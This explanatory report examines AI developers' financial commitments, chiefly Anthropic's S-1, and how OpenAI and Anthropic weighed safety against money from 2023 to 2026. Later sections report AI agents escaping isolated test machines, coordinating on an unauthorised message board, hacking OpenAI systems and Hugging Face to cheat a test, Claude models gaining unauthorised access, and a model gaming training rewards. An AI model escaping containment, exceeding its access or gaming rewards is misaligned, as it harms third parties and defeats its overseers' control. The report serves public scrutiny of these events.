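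Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. It left the total of its commitments blank. Readers added up the parts for themselves and came to very different answers:

| Who gave the figure | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals and a further order of $125–150 billion |
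| Kahn | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | The higher figure adds deals to lease chips |
| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Compute commitments |
| Anthropic's amendment of 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |
| Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations |

The first two estimates come from Fortune magazine's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The third comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The company's own totals should replace all three. According to the 2 November amendment, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), "substantially all" of the money is for compute and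 infrastructure.

The published total of $900.9 billion for Anthropic's commitments may be incomplete. The company has ordered Google chips for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and left this order out of its table of obligations. If the published total also excludes the order, Anthropic's commitments exceed $1 trillion.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments is due within a year of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest, about half of the total, is due between 2031 and 2045.

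#### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, if a company borrows $1 billion through a note that can be exchanged for 1 per cent of its shares, and its valuation then rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, those shares are worth $2 billion. The company records a $1 billion loss, although it has paid nothing and its business has become more valuable. If its valuation had fallen instead, it would have recorded a gain.

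Anthropic's operating loss for the same six months was only $693 million. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at a positive $3.9 billion and notes that the lenders have in effect already taken their shares. The loss is therefore almost no indication of whether Anthropic can afford to delay a model.

### How the contracts bind

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The SpaceX deals, which Forlini describes, are less binding if the 90-day notice period that PitchBook reported applies to all of them.

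| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
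| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave at 90 days' notice |

Anthropic can exit its Amazon and Microsoft contracts only after a failure by the supplier, so withholding a dangerous model would not free it from either. But because Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it releases the model, they are sunk costs and in themselves no reason to release it. A manager would have a sounder argument for release if the company could not pay its bills without the model's revenue.

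Anthropic also leases chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic rents the equipment. Its rent totals $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Forlini reports that suppliers may help finance these projects, with up to $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

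Separate companies, known as special-purpose vehicles, do some of the borrowing. A vehicle borrows money to buy chips, rents them to a developer and repays the loan with the rent. If the rent stops, the lender can take the chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one vehicle that leases Google chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. A developer can thus depend on a large debt that another company owes.

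Lenders to such vehicles worry about what second-hand chips will be worth. S&P reports growing use of residual value guarantees, in which someone promises to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed price. If a company guarantees that a batch of chips will be worth $5 billion when the lease ends, and they sell for $2 billion, it owes $3 billion. A slowdown in AI could trigger many of these guarantees at once, since every owner would be selling into the same weak market.

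#### Long promises, short income

Anthropic's customers can cut their spending much more easily than Anthropic can. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. That is just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic has since said it must pay to others.

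The company can afford the near-term payments. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed over the following year. It also had $14.8 billion of unused credit. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

Even so, meeting the commitments depends on growth. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, against $451.6 billion of payments due in the same period. Adding its cash and investments would bring the total to $420 billion, which would not cover the payments even before paying staff. Money from the November share sale could fill the gap but would leave little for other costs. According to the filing, Anthropic's ability to pay depends on rapid growth in customers and revenue.

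This makes promised money harder to separate from expected growth. A developer with no commitments could accept flat revenue and a lower share price, but Anthropic has signed contracts that it can honour comfortably only if it grows.

In the third quarter, however, Anthropic had too little capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Holding back a model that quarter could have saved Anthropic money by reducing how much short-term compute it rented, which costs considerably more than compute under its multi-year contracts. The minimum payments become a burden only when a company has more capacity than it can use.

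### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Much of the money that developers spend on chips and cloud services comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the announcement of its February funding, lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, both of which also supply OpenAI. Before Anthropic's share sale, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and the chip companies AMD, Micron and TSMC were among the investors who agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

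Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets its cash back as revenue and also owns shares in the developer. But if demand for AI weakens, the chipmaker loses orders and its stake in the developer loses value. The arrangement can make sense when chips are scarce and the developer has real customers, but it also makes the chipmaker depend more on good news about the developer.

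Amazon earned $62.6 billion after tax in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that its accounts for the quarter included $53.4 billion of pretax income from outside its ordinary business, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. The pretax and after-tax figures are not directly comparable, but the gain was plainly a large part of the quarter's profit. Anthropic's minimum payments also make up about 19 per cent of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract. If Anthropic admitted a serious danger, Amazon could therefore lose money on its Anthropic shares, its cloud revenue and any financing it had provided.

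Bénabou's model of shared denial applies most readily to groups like this, where each member's losses depend on what the others do. Cross-shareholdings alone are not enough for the model to apply, however. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and a company with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI would lose less if customers moved from one to the other.

### Who would lose from a slowdown

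A general slowdown would hurt nearly everyone in the industry, but not in the same way:

| Party | What it has at stake | How a slowdown would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Orders for new equipment | Sales fall once customers stop expanding |
| Hyperscalers | Data centres, minimum payments, shares in developers | Capacity stands idle and the shares fall |
| Data-centre landlords | Long leases | They lose little while the tenant pays, but a great deal if it fails |
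| Lenders and guarantors | Loans backed by chips, rent or guarantees | Borrowers default as second-hand prices fall |
| Developers' shareholders | Expected profits | The valuation falls |
| Employees | Unsold shares and future pay | Wealth and job security fall together |
| Electricity customers | Power plants and lines built for data centres | Bills may rise to cover unused equipment |

Chipmakers depend on growth more than their customers do. A hypothetical group of customers has 10 million chips and must replace a fifth of them each year. To have 50 per cent more chips next year, the customers must buy 5 million to expand and 2 million as replacements. If they stay at 10 million, they keep all their computing power but buy only the 2 million replacements, so the chipmaker sells 71 per cent fewer chips than if they had expanded. With Nvidia valued at $3.6 trillion in November 2026, chipmakers'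 shareholders have at least as much to fear from a general slowdown as developers' shareholders do.

An admission by one developer about a particular model would hurt fewer companies than a general slowdown. If Anthropic withdrew a model and its customers moved to OpenAI, the chips that had served Anthropic could serve OpenAI instead. A chipmaker without a large stake in Anthropic would lose little. Anthropic's shareholders and employees would bear most of the loss, along with suppliers such as Amazon that had invested heavily in it. So the companies with the most reason to oppose a general slowdown do not always have a reason to hide faults in a particular model.

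Those who would lose money do not necessarily have a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and the shares of its business partners mostly carry no votes. Suppliers would have to press Anthropic in other ways, for example by giving their own AI products priority for scarce chips, which the filing lists as a risk. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out, however, that the founders and employees, who do have a financial stake, can together overrule the trust.

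The public carries some of the financial risk without having chosen it. According to the Bulletin, 62 per cent of Americans reported owning shares in 2025, and the 20 largest companies made up 52 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Power companies planned to spend $1.4 trillion on electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030 and were raising prices for all their customers to pay for it. Nearly 30 US states had proposed or approved separate rates for large users such as data centres. Some were also working on exit fees for data centres that close early, so that households would bear less of the loss.

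### How chips differ from oil fields

AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, as newer ones overtake them and heavy use wears them out. Oil fields and refineries can operate for decades, and in 2014 ExxonMobil expected to take 16 years on average to produce its proven reserves. The Bulletin contrasts AI chips with the internet fibre that companies laid before the dot-com crash of 2000, which new firms bought cheaply and used for decades.

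The short life of AI chips increases the pressure to keep going in one way and reduces it in another. An idle chip loses perhaps a fifth of its useful life every year, whereas oil left in the ground may still be sellable in ten years, so a pause costs the chip's owner more, and sooner. But an AI company that stopped buying chips would have little left to write off after about five years, so it could shed its exposure faster than an oil company could.

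A data centre's buildings and power lines last longer than its chips. Some of Anthropic's compute deals run for 20 years. If a data centre needs new chips every five years, its owner must fit it out four times in that period. Each refit is a chance to stop, but the long lease also gives the tenant a reason to continue.

Chips are also more flexible than oil fields. Strict climate policy threatens the only thing an oil field produces. Under a rule against training more powerful AI models, companies could still sell existing models, and the chips used for training could run those models for customers instead. A company that had to withdraw a dangerous model could often run an older one on the same equipment.

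The value of this flexibility depends on demand. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Figures from the research firm Sacra imply that the company spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months. On these numbers, customers' use would have to grow to nearly four times its level to fill all the capacity. Demand was rising fast enough to make that conceivable within a year or two. But if every developer stopped training at once, they would all be trying to fill spare capacity, and prices would probably drop.

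AI's exposure is also more concentrated than that of oil and gas. A few companies whose value rests on expectations could lose as much as an entire industry that owns wells. Semieniuk and Holden calculated that oil and gas owners worldwide could lose $1.4 trillion of expected profit under stricter climate policy. At November 2026 valuations, a fall of about 16 per cent in the combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX would erase the same amount. The comparison is rough, because a drop in share prices is not the same as a lost stream of profit, and SpaceX has a large business outside AI.

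### Money spent against expected growth

A simple comparison suggests that valuations create more pressure than capital spending. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, or $20 billion a year. If 40 per cent of them stand idle for one year, the company wastes $8 billion. A 10 per cent fall in a valuation of $1.75 trillion costs shareholders $175 billion, about 22 times as much.

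A delay in profits could cause a fall of that size without a catastrophe. If investors discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and come to expect all of a company's profits one year later than before, the company's value falls by 9.1 per cent. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is $159 billion. Delaying every future model by a year could have roughly this effect, even if each model eventually earned as much as planned.

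The two losses fall on different people. The company pays for the idle chips in cash. A lower share price hurts shareholders at once but doesn't directly reduce the company's cash, though it matters to the company when it needs to raise money or pays staff in shares. Investors may also object less to a pause that prevents an accident, since the accident could have cost them more. For a well-funded developer with a high valuation, the main financial reason to play down danger is therefore probably the growth it still expects, more than the money it has already spent.

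The conclusion may not hold for companies with heavy debts. A hypothetical data-centre company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan. At 9 per cent interest over five years, it must repay about $2.06 billion a year. Fully used, the chips bring in $3 billion a year and cost $0.4 billion to run, which leaves $0.54 billion after repayments. If 40 per cent of the chips stand idle, revenue drops to $1.8 billion and the company is $0.66 billion short. It would default in its first year unless it found more money. To cover its running costs and repayments, it needs to keep about 82 per cent of its chips rented out.

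The owner in this example needs today's customers to keep paying, whether or not it grows, because it still owes money on a purchase it has already made. The repayments are still to come, so this is not the sunk-cost error. The company's shareholders can lose no more than their $2 billion, and the lender bears any further loss. Owners close to default may therefore take risks that a company with more of its own money would refuse.

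Large hyperscalers fall somewhere between the two cases. They have big existing businesses, but if S&P is right, their past spending will leave them needing outside money for years. The prospect of growth attracts that money, and its cost will depend partly on how much growth lenders expect.

The two kinds of exposure should lead companies to resist different things. A developer with little debt and a very high valuation has the most to lose from limits on future models. An indebted data-centre owner could tolerate such limits if existing models kept its chips in use, but would suffer badly if a popular model were withdrawn. The owner would rarely see a model's test results or decide whether to release it, so it would have to exert influence through contracts with developers or by lobbying governments.

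## What AI developers did when safety and money conflicted, 2023 to 2026

An AI developer's managers see its test results before outsiders do and decide how to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions between November 2023 and November 2026, while each company's valuation rose more than tenfold.

### OpenAI's board against its staff, November 2023

OpenAI's founders had prepared for a conflict between safety and profit by giving control of the company to a nonprofit board whose independent directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example.

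The staff, unlike the independent directors, had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Staff at a private company have few other chances to turn their shares into cash. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs at matching pay. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

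The board never said that any OpenAI system was dangerous, so this was not clearly a victory of money over safety, and the board's decision was not a general warning, a specific admission or a costly act. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, gave a somewhat different account in 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety mattered indirectly, because the directors needed reliable information to judge the risks.

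The letter is also weak evidence that owning shares made the staff deny a danger, since nobody had shown them evidence of one. They may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, fear for their jobs or reluctance to stand apart from colleagues. A better test would have been a staff vote to ignore a published safety finding. But the episode does show that directors without a financial stake could not overrule staff who had one, once the staff could threaten to leave together. Competition for staff helped make that threat credible.

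OpenAI's exit agreements tied money to silence more directly. Until May 2024, departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting $2 million at risk. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

### Promises to pause, and how they changed

A company can also try to settle such conflicts in advance with written rules. In a frontier safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities that its models might acquire and states how it will respond if they do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened the parts that could have forced them to hold a model back.

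| Change | Earlier rule | Later rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Riskier models allowed with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if a rival lacks comparable ones | A rival's unsafe model would raise the risk anyway and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Modest promises that hold whatever rivals do, and stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |

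OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's earlier limit, reported by Fortune (2025), with two levels. A model with "High" capability makes existing ways to cause severe harm much easier, while one with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented way to cause it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

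To use the clause about rivals, OpenAI must confirm that another developer has released such a system without comparable protection, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

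Anthropic gave up more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The next major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), said of the stricter standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

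Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second made it much easier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily read the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

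#### Cost as a reason not to see the danger

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but it thought a single company might find the higher levels impossible to meet. Anthropic thus kept its promise while this was affordable and withdrew it before it became very expensive, which fits the claim about financial exposure. But a company that discovered it had promised the impossible would have done the same, and the research organisation RAND had described one of the relevant security standards as "currently not possible".

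Another reason for the new policy concerns the willingness to admit danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, arguing for the new policy, explain that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A developer's defenders rarely make an argument so close to the claim that financial exposure makes developers less willing to admit danger.

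Anthropic had made such a judgement two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it had decided that the model could, it would have had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. The new policy then replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for its most capable models, so it did not use the decision to avoid scrutiny altogether.

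Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it may report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high without having to pause. If the cost of a pause had discouraged such admissions, its reports should now become franker. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still expect a frank report to attract less attention than a pause would have.

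#### Rivals or investors?

Both companies gave competition as a reason for loosening their rules. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy described the danger of pausing alone as one that had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

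Competition and financial exposure are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion a year and holds it back for three months. If customers wait, the developer loses at most $2.5 billion. If a fifth of them move to a rival and stay there for two years, it loses another $4 billion. The second loss depends on having rivals, and both losses depend on the expected revenue. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would give influence to less careful companies, so a developer with little money at stake might still have dropped its promise. Either competition or financial exposure could therefore explain the framework changes. The changes count as the opposite of a costly act because they removed obligations to take one.

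### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work on, exchanged findings on an unauthorised message board and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and most of it was an attempt to cheat on the test.

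OpenAI admitted specific failures in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not grasped how significant this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests.

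OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the attack. Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Staying silent would have meant deceiving Hugging Face. The admission also put little existing revenue at risk, because OpenAI had never meant to sell the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's account suggests that the signs were missed because of poor communication between teams, and gives no indication that anyone ignored them to save money.

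OpenAI was less restrictive about what outsiders could see. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

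The investigation made the incident look much worse. Roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, not the one or two people had assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators published their 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A company determined to protect its share price could have given the investigators less access or delayed publication until after the sale.

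### What OpenAI's August pause covered and cost

Separate tests of an unreleased model called Astra had meanwhile raised another concern. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later it announced that it had slowed down. The slowdown mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what stopped:

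- For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, with no date for starting it.
- It suspended many other uses of Astra until it could move them to more secure systems.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products continued during the pause.

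The pause was narrower than the framework seemed to require. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, yet some training of Astra continued under the company's strictest security rules. OpenAI could reply that these rules were the safeguards. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, which it had expected to do before any model approached the Critical level. Toner, the former director, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing meant taking however long was needed to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

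OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, so even $15 million is less than four hours' revenue. The experts' estimate doesn't include the pause, which could have cost far more. If the pause had delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by two weeks, and investors discounted those profits at 10 per cent a year, the company's value would have fallen by about 0.37 per cent, or roughly $3 billion at the $840 billion valuation implied by its February funding.

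The true cost of those two weeks was probably lower, because sales and much of the research continued. But the hold on the largest run lasted longer, and the new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that it would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The August pause counts as a costly act because it has a date, two findings prompted it, and outsiders can roughly estimate its cost. It also affected future models, on which OpenAI's valuation largely rests, though the delay was only two weeks.

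OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research systems, which any company would want to repair before using again. It also risked losing staff. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused. The fear of losing staff, who had forced the company to take back its chief executive in 2023, may have pushed it towards caution in 2026.

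Competition can't explain OpenAI's pause. High stakes and strong competition should have made the company press on, but it stopped for at least two weeks without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its pause four days later, Axios described the announcement as blinking first, although the two-week pause must have begun before Anthropic's statement.

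### Anthropic's own pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A British government institute reported another a few days later. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also made a specific admission, attributing these incidents partly to faults in the models. The models had explained away signs that they were connected to the real internet, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

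In the same post, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause had probably begun before its statement of 14 August. Both statements can be true, since halting some risky training tasks is less than pausing a whole model, but the earlier one gave a more confident impression.

The post also describes sacrifices Anthropic made before the incidents. In February the company noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, and threw away three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time.

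These acts cost money, but some also improved the product. A model that learns to fool its graders writes worse code for paying customers, so a company interested only in profit might also have discarded the three days of training. The suspension of new features is stronger evidence, because customers would have paid for them. But a company that fears the theft of its models also has a commercial reason to improve security.

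Anthropic also acknowledged a small failure of the kind that research on motivated belief would predict. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have wanted to keep training on schedule, or may have been overwhelmed because Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them.

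Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of one-off decisions by each company.

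#### What the staff asked for

After the July incident, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

Some OpenAI employees signed the letter even though they had far more valuable shares at stake than in November 2023, which suggests that financial interest does not reliably keep employees quiet. But the letter was a general warning and asked for a slowdown that would affect every company, so employees could sign it without accepting that their own employer should fall behind. The signatories were also a self-selected minority, whereas almost all of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter.

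### Amodei's call for a slower pace, September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he was worried that AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement), and that this might outpace people's ability to control it. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

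In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His support for slower development grew while his company's valuation multiplied, the opposite of what the claim about financial exposure predicts for general warnings. But the evidence of danger had also grown, and so had Anthropic's lead over many competitors. A slowdown that applies to every company threatens one near the front less than one trying to catch up.

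The essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic adopted only the first of them alone:

| Step | Who has to act | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, whatever others do | Under way |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Amodei had outlined a law |
| Coordination with authoritarian countries | The US and other governments | Up to governments |

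Amodei had a legal reason for making the second step conditional. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support, so a company could sincerely want a joint slowdown and be unable to arrange one. But the law did not prevent Anthropic from slowing down alone, as it and OpenAI had each briefly done in August.

#### How rivals replied

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the call to slow AI as a rare moment of agreement between competing developers, but noted that other forces still pushed for speed. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, backed the call within two days. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei had both already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

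Support from direct competitors suggests that large financial stakes do not prevent people from discussing a slowdown. The leaders who gave it ran companies that investors valued at trillions of dollars in total, and their approval could have alarmed those investors. Yet approving a conditional plan requires nothing of a company until the condition is met. It can also be useful, since each leader can truthfully say that he is ready to slow down and is waiting for the others. Competition explains this pattern at least as well as financial exposure does, because a developer with a modest valuation would also prefer a joint slowdown to a lone one.

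#### What had changed by November

In his November sequel, Amodei outlined legislation based on the second step. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and provide for slower frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken "first steps" towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to make them more formal over time. By then, the White House had recommended similar measures to the industry.

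Outside evaluators had started work. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. These organisations may publish their findings independently but must accept some redactions and requests for delay.

OpenAI's decision fits what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. If he is right, competition can push developers to admit more about AI's dangers, as well as less. Although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, Amodei believes the race works best when the most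 responsible company is also the leading one, which would make Anthropic's commercial success a contribution to safety. That belief deserves extra scrutiny, because anyone in his position would like to think that profit and duty coincide.

Companies kept releasing new models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. This doesn't prove that either company broke its word, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, not as stopping technical progress. But it does mean that two months after the essay, the clearest change was in who could look inside the companies.

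### Are the warnings advertisements?

Some critics suspect that companies warn about danger to advertise their models' power or to hold back rivals. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as an attempt to position Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that his fears conveniently hurt his competitors. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had mocked Amodei for supposedly believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this. Huang has a financial interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer.

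The objection is most plausible for OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August. The company said that a model it had not yet released might carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and a customer looking for help with cyberdefence could easily have read that as a recommendation. Parts of the Hugging Face report could be read the same way, since agents that find unknown flaws in other companies' software are plainly capable.

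A warning can be both true and profitable, so defenders of the companies can't rule out a commercial motive by citing similar warnings from scientists who own no shares in them. Conduct that an advertiser would avoid is more informative. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had missed signs of trouble in May and that nobody had been monitoring the agents properly. Those facts make the company look careless without making its models look more powerful.

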